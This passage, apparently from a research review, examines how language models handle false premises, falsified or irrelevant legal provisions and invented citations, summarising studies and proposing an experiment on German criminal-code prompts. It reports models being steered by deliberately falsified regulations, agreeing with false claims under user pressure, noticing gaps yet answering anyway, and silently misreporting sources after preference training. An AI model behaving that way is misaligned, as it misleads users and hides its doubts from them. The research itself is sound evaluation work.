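Researchers had already measured the same weakness with US court decisions. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models what a named judge had argued in a dissent, using real cases and real judges who had not dissented in them. They also asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it never overruled. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the false premise, based on 1,000 questions per figure.

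| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, appeals courts | False overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

The overruling prompt limited the answer to the year, so a model had to disobey part of the instruction to correct the mistake. That may have raised the rates in the last column. The dissent question had no such limit, but GPT-4 did worse on it.

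Llama 2 scores very well here because it often said that the case or the judge did not exist, which Dahl and colleagues counted as a successful rejection. But in a separate task that asked whether particular cases were real, Llama 2 denied the existence of all 15,000 real cases when the prompt included a few worked examples.

When Dahl and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Llama 2 without examples, both models distinguished real cases from invented ones. GPT-4 accepted between 76 and 83 percent of the real cases, depending on the level of court, and at most 7 percent of the invented ones. Llama 2 accepted between 70 and 84 percent of the real cases and none of the invented ones. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the two models simply prefer to deny that any case exists, but these results are better than that conclusion suggests. An invented name such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong"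 may have been easy to spot by its style, however. GPT-3.5 recognised more than 99 percent of the real cases, but it also accepted 66 to 97 percent of the invented ones.

Several of the same researchers then tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first search a database of legal documents and then give the results to a language model. *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes more than 200 questions, some of which mimicked a user with a mistaken understanding of the law. The tools generally handled those questions well.

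They were less reliable overall. Two of them gave incorrect information more than 17 percent of the time, and a third did so more than 34 percent of the time. One tool also agreed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision that established a right to same-sex marriage, and explained that she did so because of her views on international copyright. (She joined the majority, and the case had nothing to do with copyright.)

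A search would plausibly help with false premises because, if it finds the actual decision, the model has a text that contradicts the user. This protection depends on the text being genuine and relevant.

### Does reasoning before the answer help?

The models of 2024 mostly answered straight away. Many newer ones first write out a chain of reasoning, which gives them a chance to examine what the question assumes. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether they use it. The study is not about law. It used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false, and put each one to the models in five ways. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile, the wordings ran roughly as follows:

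1. A neutral request to verify the claim.
2. A mention that the user has heard it and would like to know more.
3. A statement that people widely accept it, with a request for further evidence.
4. A request for help with an article confirming it.
5. A demand for a comprehensive report confirming it.

An AI judge then decided whether each reply agreed with the claim. Its decisions matched the majority view of three human annotators well, with an F1 score of .93. The table shows how often the models challenged the false claims, averaged over the five wordings.

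| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% |

Reasoning helped every model, but with it the models still left between 26 and 42 percent of the false claims unchallenged. Across true and false claims together, reasoning improved accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points.

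The wording of the prompt mattered more than reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 84 percent of the false claims after a neutral question and 59 percent after a demand for a report. Its agreement with true claims rose from 80 to 91 percent, so the insistent wording made it more likely to agree with whatever the user asserted. Without reasoning, it challenged 83 percent of the false claims after a neutral question and 45 percent after a demand, so reasoning helped mainly with the demands.

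The last two wordings are a rather harsh test, since they instruct the model to argue for one side, which is what some users want. The third wording seems a fairer measure of whether a model corrects a mistaken user. With that wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning challenged 76 percent of the false claims and GPT-OSS 20B challenged 63 percent.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 cases in which a reasoning model had supported a false claim. In 57 percent of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning that a reader who checked only the final answer would miss.

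There are two reasons to expect worse results with an obscure legal provision. First, the models' training data probably contains far more about the Sphinx than about the articles of a Saudi statute. Second, the false claim was the subject of the question in this study, whereas "Is this post punishable under § 1000?" assumes that the paragraph exists and asks about the post. Newer models may do better, however, since the study ran in December 2025 and January 2026 and included none of the strongest models of late 2026.

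### Falsified legal documents

So far the false part has been a short statement in the question, but a prompt can also contain a whole false legal text, for instance because a search tool retrieved a corrupted copy. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about EU law.

Each question was about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. A language model wrote the questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The researchers then asked every question under three conditions: without the documents, with the original documents, and with altered ones.

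The model that had written the questions also produced the altered documents. It received each question, the right answer and the original text, and had to rewrite the text so that a reader would arrive at a wrong answer, without stating that answer. The suggested methods were changing dates, changing who or what a rule covers, changing how two rules relate, and adding distracting details. The result had to "read as legitimate legal text".

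In one example, the question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe but left herring under an older regulation. The altered version adds the word "UNIFORM" to the title, adds a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moves the provisions on herring to a less obvious place. A reader would naturally conclude that the new regulation covered both fish, which is one of the wrong options.

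The prompt allowed the models to disregard the documents. It instructed them to use the texts when relevant and reliable, but to "remain alert to details that may be incomplete or misleading". The same instruction came with the original documents, so it did not reveal which version the models had.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column comes from a parallel test in which the researchers altered background passages for medical exam questions.

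| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, original | EU law, altered | Medicine, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

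With the altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The text therefore led them to particular wrong answers, as its author had intended, rather than just confusing them.

The researchers split the documents into chunks and altered different proportions of the chunks. Making a fifth of the context false was enough to lower GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4 percent with the original documents to 35.7 percent.

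Questions about repeal are the most relevant to a provision that is no longer in force. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.8 percent of them correctly with the original documents and 7.1 percent with the altered documents.

#### Should the models have resisted?

A careful lawyer might not have done much better with the same materials. The researchers designed the questions so that nobody could answer them properly without the documents, and then falsified the documents. A lawyer who had never heard of the herring rules would also have relied on the regulation provided. To that extent, the test measures whether a model can detect a good forgery by reading it, which is difficult.

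The comparison with the first column is more damaging because the models had some relevant knowledge there. If GPT-OSS 120B knew some answers and guessed at random among the four options on the other questions, its score of 62.6 percent means that it knew about half of the answers. It got 13.4 percent right with the altered documents, so under this assumption the false text overturned at least 73 percent of the answers it knew. The model may have inferred some of those answers from the wording of the options, which would lower the figure. Still, it often had a correct answer available and gave a wrong one after reading the false text.

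Molfetta and colleagues set the reasoning effort of the GPT-OSS models to "low" and gave Gemini a similar limit. More reasoning might have exposed some contradictions, but the researchers suspect it might also have produced better justifications for the false text.

#### Are larger models more gullible?

Molfetta and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that larger models resist false authority less. With the altered legal documents, the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-OSS model did worse by 0.3 points, or three or four questions out of 1,127. The overall trend depends on comparing models from different developers, which differ in much more than size. In medicine, the two GPT-OSS models resisted false authority far better than the smaller models did.

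The study also reports a "Citation Sycophancy Index", on which a higher score is supposed to mean more resistance. If G is the share of correct answers with the original documents and C the share with the altered ones, then

index = 1 − (G − C) / (1 − C) = (1 − G) / (1 − C)

The right-hand form is the error rate with the original documents divided by the error rate with the altered ones. A model's score can therefore rise because it makes more mistakes with the originals. Llama 3.1 8B scores 46.9 percent on the index and GPT-OSS 120B scores 8.7 percent, but Llama got 32 percent of the questions wrong with the originals, compared with 7.5 percent for GPT-OSS. If GPT-OSS had also got 32 percent wrong with the originals, its index would have been 37 percent, even with the same error rate on the altered documents. About three quarters of the gap between the two models comes from their different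 error rates with the originals.

Larger size did not protect models against false documents in these results. GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the best of the seven models with genuine documents but among the three worst with false ones.

The claim that law is more vulnerable than medicine holds clearly for the two GPT-OSS models and slightly for Gemini, but the other four models scored lower in medicine when the texts were false. The alterations in the two fields also weren't equivalent, since the legal ones rearranged the text more and the medical ones replaced more words.

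### A genuine provision for the wrong crime

Real legal text can also mislead models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, gave five models from 2023 and 2024 the facts of Chinese criminal cases and asked which of four crimes the defendant might be guilty of. The three wrong options were crimes that lawyers easily confuse with the right one.

The researchers treat a legal judgment as a syllogism, in which the rule is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the conclusion follows from both. They added misleading material at each step. For the rule, they quoted the provision on one of the similar crimes and told the model that it could refer to that provision. In another version, they named the similar crime in the question without quoting the provision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the smaller of their two datasets, which has 3,323 cases.

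| Model | Nothing added | Right provision | Similar crime's provision | Similar crime named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 77.7 | 84.0 | 72.8 | 65.3 |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4 | 83.4 | 65.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1 | 79.8 | 62.5 | 51.9 |
| LLaMA3, tuned for Chinese | 67.9 | 83.4 | 47.1 | 50.4 |
| Farui, a legal model | 84.9 | 88.8 | 82.4 | 75.8 |

Every model did better with the right provision and worse with the wrong one, so none of them was ignoring the text. LLaMA3 gained the most from the right provision and lost the most from the wrong one, while Farui gained and lost the least. For those two models at least, the tendency to use the supplied rule led to both the gains and the losses.

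For four of the five models, naming the wrong crime in the question hurt performance more than quoting its provision. A quoted provision contains the conditions that the facts fail to meet, so a model can notice the mismatch. The name alone suggests an answer without giving the model any conditions to check it against.

At the second step, Hu and colleagues added features from the legal definition of the similar crime to the end of the case description, and accuracy fell by 7 to 25 points. It is debatable whether the whole drop counts as error, since a sentence at the end of a case description looks like one of the facts.

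The third step added someone's opinion that the defendant had committed the similar crime. Farui's score fell from 84.9 percent to 74.3 percent when the opinion came from a pupil, and to between 55 and 66 percent when it came from a lawyer or a judge. The speaker's status clearly affected the score, although it changed neither the facts nor the law.

Text that pointed to a particular wrong crime made the models less accurate. Adding text was not harmful in itself, since no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.3 points when the researchers added "It was a fine day" to the facts.

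### Ignoring a number and trusting a text

Here the models followed false texts even when they had permission not to, while in the German experiment they largely disregarded the paragraph cited in the prompt. These results are compatible because a bare number such as § 324 gives a model very little to go on, whereas two pages of regulation that address the exact question in detail can outweigh what the model learned in training.

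The same model can therefore show both weaknesses. Command R+'s judgments of the posts were close to those of the hate-speech experts when the prompt cited the trespass paragraph by number, but bore little resemblance to them when the prompt quoted its text. Nobody tested the model with a falsified version of § 130, but its reliance on the quoted text suggests that such a version might well have misled it.

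Two of the 2026 studies tested GPT-OSS 120B. It correctly answered 91 percent of the GDPR questions in Alrajeh's test, which included traps and false premises, but only 13 percent of the questions in the test by Molfetta and colleagues, which used falsified documents. The questions were different, but both sets were about EU law. A buyer who saw only the first result might think the model was good at catching false citations.

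Models need to be tested with both irrelevant and falsified provisions, because the same behaviour can fail one test and pass the other. For example, a model could be asked twice whether a post calling for violence against the Dutch is punishable under the cited paragraph of the German Criminal Code, once with the genuine text of § 123 on trespass and once with a falsified § 130(1) that protects only religious groups.

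| How the model answers | Genuine § 123 (correct: no) | Falsified § 130(1) (correct: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges how hateful the post is | Yes, wrong | Yes, right |
| Applies whatever text the prompt contains | No, right | No, wrong |
| Compares the text with the real law, then applies the real law | No, right | Yes, right |

The first model ignores the law completely but would look robust in a test with falsified texts, and the second would look careful in a test with irrelevant provisions. A study therefore has to include both kinds of prompt to identify the third.

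The correct answers in the last column also depend on how the question is worded. If it asks whether the post is punishable "according to this text", as Ludwig and colleagues' text prompts did, then a model that applies the falsified version is doing what the user asked. Dahl and colleagues note that when a prompt contains something untrue, a model cannot be faithful to both the prompt and the facts. They suggest that the better choice may depend on the user. People without a lawyer probably need the facts, while an experienced lawyer might prefer a model that sticks to the supplied material.

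Telling models to trust their training over the prompt would not solve the problem, because a model trained before an amendment would then keep applying the old law even when the prompt quoted the new wording. The wording alone often doesn't show whether a surprising provision is fake or a recent amendment, so someone has to check it against an official source.

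## Why would a model answer without using the provision, and how could one tell?

A model that calls a hateful post punishable under § 324 may lack the information that § 324 covers water pollution. It may also have interpreted "criminally relevant" as a question about crime in general, or inferred the task from the post and ignored the number. Or it may have detected the mismatch and answered anyway, perhaps because its training to react to hateful content outweighed the provision in the prompt.

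Missing knowledge is consistent with most of what Ludwig and colleagues found for Command R+. It is much less consistent with their findings for Qwen 2, and the published results can't distinguish between the other explanations for that model, though a fairly inexpensive experiment could.

### Does the model know what the number refers to?

Two tests from autumn 2026 measured how well models remember which provision covers what. Neither includes German law, but they give some idea of how easily a model could fail to recall what § 324 covers.

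Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions. In one part of the test, the models had to answer from memory and cite the sections they relied on, and the researchers checked whether each section existed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. At the other end of the range, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, invented 53.0 percent of the sections it cited.

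Most of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that doesn't exist. The other 3,606 named a real law but a section it doesn't have, as a citation of § 1000 of the German Criminal Code would.

The best models evidently know fairly well which Thai sections exist, but they chose which sections to cite and could stay with the ones they remembered well. In the German experiment, the prompt supplied the section number and the model had to recall the content. A lawyer who always quotes § 130 correctly might still not know what § 324 covers.

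A section can also exist and be the wrong one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access and had an AI judge check 5,140 of their citations. Of these, 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent named a real norm that didn't support the claim, and 1.6 percent named one that doesn't exist. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 90.3 percent right and NVIDIA's Nemotron 49B got 23.1 percent. (GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but a legal team that verified the norms one by one agreed with its "wrong or invented" flag in 91 percent of cases.)

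When these models cited a wrong norm, it was almost always a real one. A model that makes this mistake could easily accept § 324 as a provision on hate speech, because the number looks right and the model has learned only roughly what the section covers.

A model that rarely invents norms may still answer incorrectly when asked whether a given norm exists. Questions about existence were among the hardest in the Colombian test, averaging .28 on a correctness scale from 0 to 1, compared with .36 for short-answer questions overall. Command R, a smaller relative of Command R+, came last among the 15 models on the multiple-choice questions, with 57.7 percent correct, where guessing would give 25 percent.

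Missing knowledge is therefore a plausible explanation for the results from prompts that gave only the provision's number. If it is the right explanation, quoting the provision should solve the problem. This nearly worked for Command R+, but Qwen 2 kept most of its agreement with the § 130 labels even when the prompt quoted a rule on trespass or water pollution.

Knowing a rule doesn't ensure that a model can apply it, either. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues put the court's own sections in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them, the open-weight models reached the court's verdict in 39 to 79 percent of their answers and the proprietary ones in 72 to 92 percent.

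Missing knowledge of § 324 also doesn't explain why Command R+ and Qwen 2 sorted the posts somewhat as the experts had under § 130. A model without that knowledge could respond that it doesn't recognise the provision, or answer "no" to be safe.

### The words "criminally relevant"

The wording of the question may lead a model to answer without using the provision. People use "criminally relevant" loosely for anything the police might take an interest in. A reader in a hurry could take "criminally relevant according to § 324" to mean "Is this post a crime?" and treat the number as only a reference to where the offence is found. "Does this post meet every element of § 324?" would be harder to misread in this way.

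The phrase can't be the whole explanation for Command R+. The text prompts contain it too, and with those prompts the model's agreement with the § 130 labels almost vanished under the wrong provisions. The model could also sort the posts without the phrase. It agreed with the experts better (.41 against .32) when asked whether a post was "covered by freedom of speech under Article 5(1)" of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, a question that doesn't mention crime.

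Qwen 2 seems more likely to be responding to the phrase. Its kappa was .00 on the free-speech question but between .28 and .37 on number-only prompts about criminal relevance, whatever the number. Still, the two questions differ in more than one phrase, and the .00 may only mean that Qwen 2 gave every post the same answer about free speech. The study includes only one example of each prompt, so readers can't check whether all six paraphrases used the phrase.

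*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats a model's failure to decline to answer as a sign that it has answered a different question from the one the user asked. On this view, a model that answers "yes" when the prompt cites § 1000 has replaced an unanswerable question with a related, answerable one, such as whether the post is illegal at all. This describes the error well, but doesn't establish whether the phrase, the post, or both led to the replacement.

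### Guessing the task from the text

A model may also guess what people usually want to know about such a text and answer that, regardless of the instruction. Researchers had seen similar behaviour well before anyone tested for it with criminal-code paragraphs.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models two sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first. For example, "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" doesn't imply that someone found them. They then replaced that question with misleading ones, irrelevant remarks, or nothing.

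T0++, a model trained to follow hundreds of written instructions, scored 78 percent both when the question was "Are we justified in saying" followed by the second sentence and when it was "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored 52.7 percent. T0++ scored 72 percent when the prompt had no question, only a remark that Middle English had thankfully lost most of its inflections.

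Other results in the study show that the instruction had some effect. Models did far worse when nothing stood between the two sentences. When T0++ had no solved examples to learn from, it also did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind. Webson and Pavlick point out that a model that ignored its prompts entirely would show no such differences.

The same argument applies to cited provisions. Command R+'s scores varied with the number, and for four of the five models that Sadhu and colleagues tested this way, a placeholder authority changed more verdicts than rewording did. The cited authority therefore seems to have some effect on the answer, though often in the wrong way.

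#### What people do with such prompts

The 2021 study assumed that people would do badly with useless instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on workers from an online platform in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* Each worker saw one test prompt, then some control questions. For the misleading prompts, the researchers chose sentence pairs on which the stated task and the usual task had opposite answers, so a single "yes" or "no" showed which task someone had done.

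When the instruction was misleading, people generally followed it. T0++ and another instruction-trained model, Flan-T5, often did the usual task instead, and so did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its results varied a lot between prompts. For instance, when asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it always judged whether one followed from the other instead.

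People and models performed similarly when the instruction was irrelevant. With the remark about Middle English, people scored .79 on the usual task, and the four models scored between .67 and .83. People who get no usable instruction apparently, and sensibly, guess the question from the material.

Whether "according to § 324" is misleading or merely irrelevant depends on what the reader knows. A German criminal lawyer would find both the question and its answer clear, and would be disregarding the instruction if they sorted the posts by hatefulness. Someone who has never looked at the code would learn about as little from the number as from the remark about Middle English. They might well judge whether the post is criminal and feel that they had answered the question.

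Missing knowledge and guessing can therefore combine when the model doesn't recognise the number and guesses a task from the post instead. This completes the explanation for Command R+.

This doesn't justify Qwen 2's answers, because anyone who reads a provision about entering premises without permission can see that it has nothing to do with a post about refugees. Qwen 2's kappa of .27 with the original wording on trespass looks more like the case of T0++ answering the grammar question.

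Newer models probably guess less, as GPT-5's perfect score on Posner and Saran's car-accident case suggests.

### Does the model notice the problem and answer anyway?

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can sometimes catch it noticing a problem that the answer doesn't mention.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two such models questions that lacked necessary information. Many were maths problems, and others came from medicine, history and science. An AI judge read the reasoning to see whether the model had noticed the gap, and the answer to see whether it had declined to give a solution.

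| Model | Prompt | Noticed the gap | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Plain | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | "Check first" | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Plain | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | "Check first" | 72.8% | 65.8% |

With the plain prompt, both models still answered about 60 percent of the questions on which they had detected the gap. The "check first" prompt instructed them to verify that they had all the information and to say so if they didn't. With it, they detected the gap somewhat more often, but mainly they acted on it more often, in over 90 percent of the cases where they detected it. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about three percentage points.

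In the same way, a model could partly detect the problem with § 1000 and still answer "yes" because the prompt asked for a verdict. But a gap in a maths problem can be detected from the prompt alone, while detecting that § 1000 doesn't exist requires some knowledge of the Criminal Code.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studied false assumptions of that second kind in 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which assumed something untrue. For each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, Wagner trained a simple classifier to tell the flawed questions from the sound ones using the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while it reads a question. The classifier's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random flawed question above a random sound one, so a score of .5 is no better than guessing.

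Detecting false assumptions from the models' hidden states gave scores between .69 and .78. Using the models' confidence in their own answers gave scores between .49 and .58, close to guessing, and a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached .59. The hidden states therefore respond moderately to false assumptions, but the models' confidence reflects almost none of this.

A classifier can find a pattern that the model never uses in producing an answer, so finding one doesn't show that the models knew about the problem. The models also couldn't reliably report the problem when asked. When told to check the assumptions first, a model challenged 57 percent of the sound questions as well. This kind of instruction helped with missing information, but here it mostly produced false alarms.

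In the study, a small model's confidence dropped sharply when it was asked about invented countries, and confidence alone separated real countries from invented ones with a score of .90. Wagner suggests that the model recognised the names as fictional. A fictitious provision such as "§ 1000" may not lower the model's confidence in this way, because it looks exactly like a real citation.

A model may also answer because the post makes the question look complete. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported statements to arithmetic problems that lacked a number, such as a price. When the statement was useless, such as where the seller was born, a model would point out that the price was missing. When the statement supplied a price, the same model used it without flagging it as unsupported. In the German experiment, the post contains plenty to base a verdict on, so a model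 that checks only whether it has enough to answer would find nothing missing when the prompt cites § 1000.

Reasoning before the answer doesn't reliably help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions that had only ordinary instruction training. The reasoning versions did worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, which the study attributes to the extra training. But Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models challenged more false claims when they reasoned. The two results are compatible because training a model to reason differs from letting it reason for longer.

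None of this shows that Command R+ or Qwen 2 detected a problem with the provision. Neither model writes out a separate chain of reasoning, and Ludwig and colleagues don't analyse the models' free-text replies.

### Training that overrides the supplied text

A model might also read the quoted provision correctly and still not follow it, because its training more strongly favors a different answer. This could only happen when the prompt quotes the provision's text, since a provision number alone gives the model no text to override.

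In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. A faithful summary would report the document's claim in both cases.

Every model reported the unwelcome claims less faithfully. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was close to zero on contested subjects where models hold no firm belief.

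The researchers also compared saved versions of the same model from different stages of training. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, the gap rose from 4.2 points after the model had learned from example answers to 31.2 points after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The errors also became harder to see. On safety-related documents, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the source without any notice rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent.

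Something similar might explain why Qwen 2 kept flagging hateful posts under a rule on water pollution. Developers train models to treat hateful content as unacceptable, and answering "no" may seem too much like approving the post. A short prompt for a verdict alone doesn't encourage the model to add that the post is hateful but doesn't break the rule.

This inference goes beyond the evidence, though. Zahraei and colleagues measured how models report a source, not how they apply a rule, and the text of § 324 doesn't contradict anything a model learned in training. The falsified EU regulations that misled models in the test by Molfetta and colleagues dealt with matters such as herring catches, which safety training presumably doesn't cover. If training does override provisions, it would probably do so for those on hate speech rather than those on fishing.

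### What the contradictory verdicts show

Another clue is how often a model's verdicts on free speech and on § 130 contradicted each other. In the study by Ludwig and colleagues, the models sometimes judged a post to be both covered by free speech and punishable under § 130, or neither. When the prompt gave only the provisions' numbers, the rate of such contradictions was 60 percent for Command R+ and 27 percent for Qwen 2. When the prompt included the provisions' texts, it was 34 percent for Command R+ and 38 percent for Qwen 2.

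The researchers treat both combinations as logically impossible, but German constitutional law is more complicated. Article 5(1) grants the freedom to express opinions, and Article 5(2) limits it through the general laws and the right to personal honour, among other things. Lawyers therefore first ask whether a statement falls within the freedom, and then whether the law may restrict it. A hateful opinion can fall within Article 5(1) and still be lawfully punishable.

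So "covered by freedom of speech under Article 5(1)" has two readings:

| Verdicts | "Covered" means within the scope of Article 5(1) | "Covered" means protected in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Covered and punishable under § 130(1) | Consistent, because a law may limit the freedom | Contradictory |
| Not covered and not punishable under § 130(1) | Possible, for example with a deliberate lie about facts | Possible, for example with a personal insult punishable under § 185 |

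Neither reading makes both combinations contradictory, so the published rates are upper limits. Since the study doesn't report the two combinations separately, the true rates could be much lower.

Even a careful lawyer who makes no mistakes could produce a high rate. Suppose again that 50 of the 150 posts are punishable. A lawyer who takes the question to be about scope might say that practically all the posts are covered, since most of them express opinions, and then say that 50 are punishable. Under the study's method, 33 percent of those pairs would count as contradictory.

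Command R+'s rate with the texts in the prompt was 34 percent. That may be a coincidence, but there is a reason to take it seriously. The prompt quoted Article 5(1) without the limits in Article 5(2), so a model that applied the quoted words faithfully would have called nearly every post covered, and its kappa with the experts would have been close to 0. Command R+'s kappa could have fallen from .41 to .04 because the model started to use the text in the prompt, as it did with the trespass provision.

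If Command R+ did call every post covered, the 34 percent is also the share of posts, about 51, that it flagged under § 130 when the prompt included the text. Qwen 2's free-speech kappa was .00 with both kinds of prompt. By similar reasoning, it flagged 27 percent of the posts when the prompt cited § 130 by number if it called every post covered, or 73 percent if it called none covered. The raw answers would show which figure, if either, is right.

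The 60 percent for Command R+ is harder to reconcile with the idea that the question made no difference. A model that only sorted posts into hateful and harmless would call the hateful ones punishable and not covered, and the harmless ones covered and not punishable, so its verdicts would never clash. Command R+'s verdicts clashed on most of the posts, so the question must have affected them, perhaps only by changing how bad a post had to be before the model objected to it. If most of the clashing pairs were "covered and punishable", that would suggest that the model applied a low threshold for "criminally relevant", as the loose-wording explanation predicts.

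### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing results leave so much open because the prompts varied only two things, the provision and whether its text was present. A better design would cross three:

- **The provision.** One that fits (§ 130), one that exists but is irrelevant (§ 324), and one that doesn't exist (§ 1000).
- **How much the prompt contains.** The number alone, the number with a title, or the number with the title and full text. Since § 1000 has neither title nor text, the researchers would have to write some on a harmless subject, such as keeping bees without a permit.
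- **A way out.** Half of the prompts would add that the model may answer "there is no such provision".

That makes 18 versions. A nineteenth would cite no law and ask only whether the post is criminally relevant, to show how the model sorts the posts without a provision. With the 150 public posts and six paraphrases, the experiment would need 17,100 answers per model.

Three small additions would help. A few prompts should ask whether the post meets "every element" of the provision instead of whether it is criminally relevant. Some should replace the hateful posts with texts about ordinary crimes, such as a boast about shoplifting. The researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what § 324 covers.

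The main result would be the yes-rate in each version. It should be 0 for § 324 and § 1000, and the explanations differ in what would bring it down:

| Explanation | § 324 by number | § 324 with title or text | § 1000 with the way out | Telling sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Many yeses | Almost none | "No such provision" about as often as for § 324 | The model can't say what § 324 covers |
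| Loose wording | Many yeses | Still many | Little change | Yeses disappear when the prompt asks about "every element" |
| Guessing the task | Many yeses | Still many | Little change | Verdicts match the prompt without any law, whatever the wording |
| Unreported doubts | Many yeses | Still many | Most yeses become "no such provision" | The model takes the way out for § 1000 but not for § 130 or § 324 |
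| Override by training | Many yeses | Still many | Little change | Yeses persist for hateful posts but not for shoplifting |

The versions with § 130 are a check. A model that also answers "no such provision" for § 130 hasn't detected anything and is just giving that answer whenever the prompt allows it, much as the model in Wagner's test challenged sound questions along with flawed ones. The researchers should also ask some of the questions twice, as a baseline.

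The prompts that give a provision's title but not its text are useful because the title is enough to show that a provision on water pollution has nothing to do with a post. If the model stops answering yes once it sees the title, it only lacked the subject of the provision. If it stops only when given the full text, missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation, and the amount of legal text may distract the model from the post.

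Judging by the published scores, Command R+ fits the row on missing knowledge. Qwen 2's results with quoted text could fit any of the other four rows. A model may also fit more than one row. If adding the provision's title removes half of the yes answers and the rest remain even with the full text, at least two causes are at work, and the researchers would have to check which posts got a different answer.

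The number-only prompts for § 324 and § 1000 are a sensible place to start, because a leading model from late 2026 may well answer "no" to nearly every post with them. If it does, there is little left to explain, and testing the other versions is less urgent.

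## What makes the provision govern the answer?

A verdict under a cited paragraph can be wrong because the paragraph doesn't exist or is irrelevant to the post, or because the model misapplies a relevant one. Quoting the text nearly solved the problem of irrelevant paragraphs for Command R+ but helped Qwen 2 much less, so quoting alone isn't enough. Other studies have split provisions into smaller questions, moved the legal logic into a separate program, or checked citations against a register.

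The separate program has the best results so far, though only for § 130(1) and with only half of the models tested. No study applied its remedy to a prompt that cites trespass or § 1000 for a hateful post, so some conclusions about those cases are inferences.

### Splitting § 130(1) into steps

Ludwig and colleagues tried several ways of prompting a model to apply § 130(1). The simplest quotes the provision and tells the model to check the target groups and the listed conduct before giving a verdict. The others split the provision's two-stage test into a chain of questions, first about the target group and then about each kind of conduct, and add each answer to the next prompt.

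The researchers also tested the chain with definitions from court decisions, with three positive and three negative examples per question, and with both. The table shows the chain's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of § 130(1) | .32 | .00 | .17 | .20 |
| Text, plus an instruction to check the elements | .17 | .12 | .09 | .15 |
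| Separate steps | .21 | .00 | .00 | .20 |
| Steps with definitions | .29 | .16 | .28 | .24 |
| Steps with examples only | .09 | .00 | .11 | .01 |
| Steps with definitions and examples | .30 | .39 | .05 | .15 |

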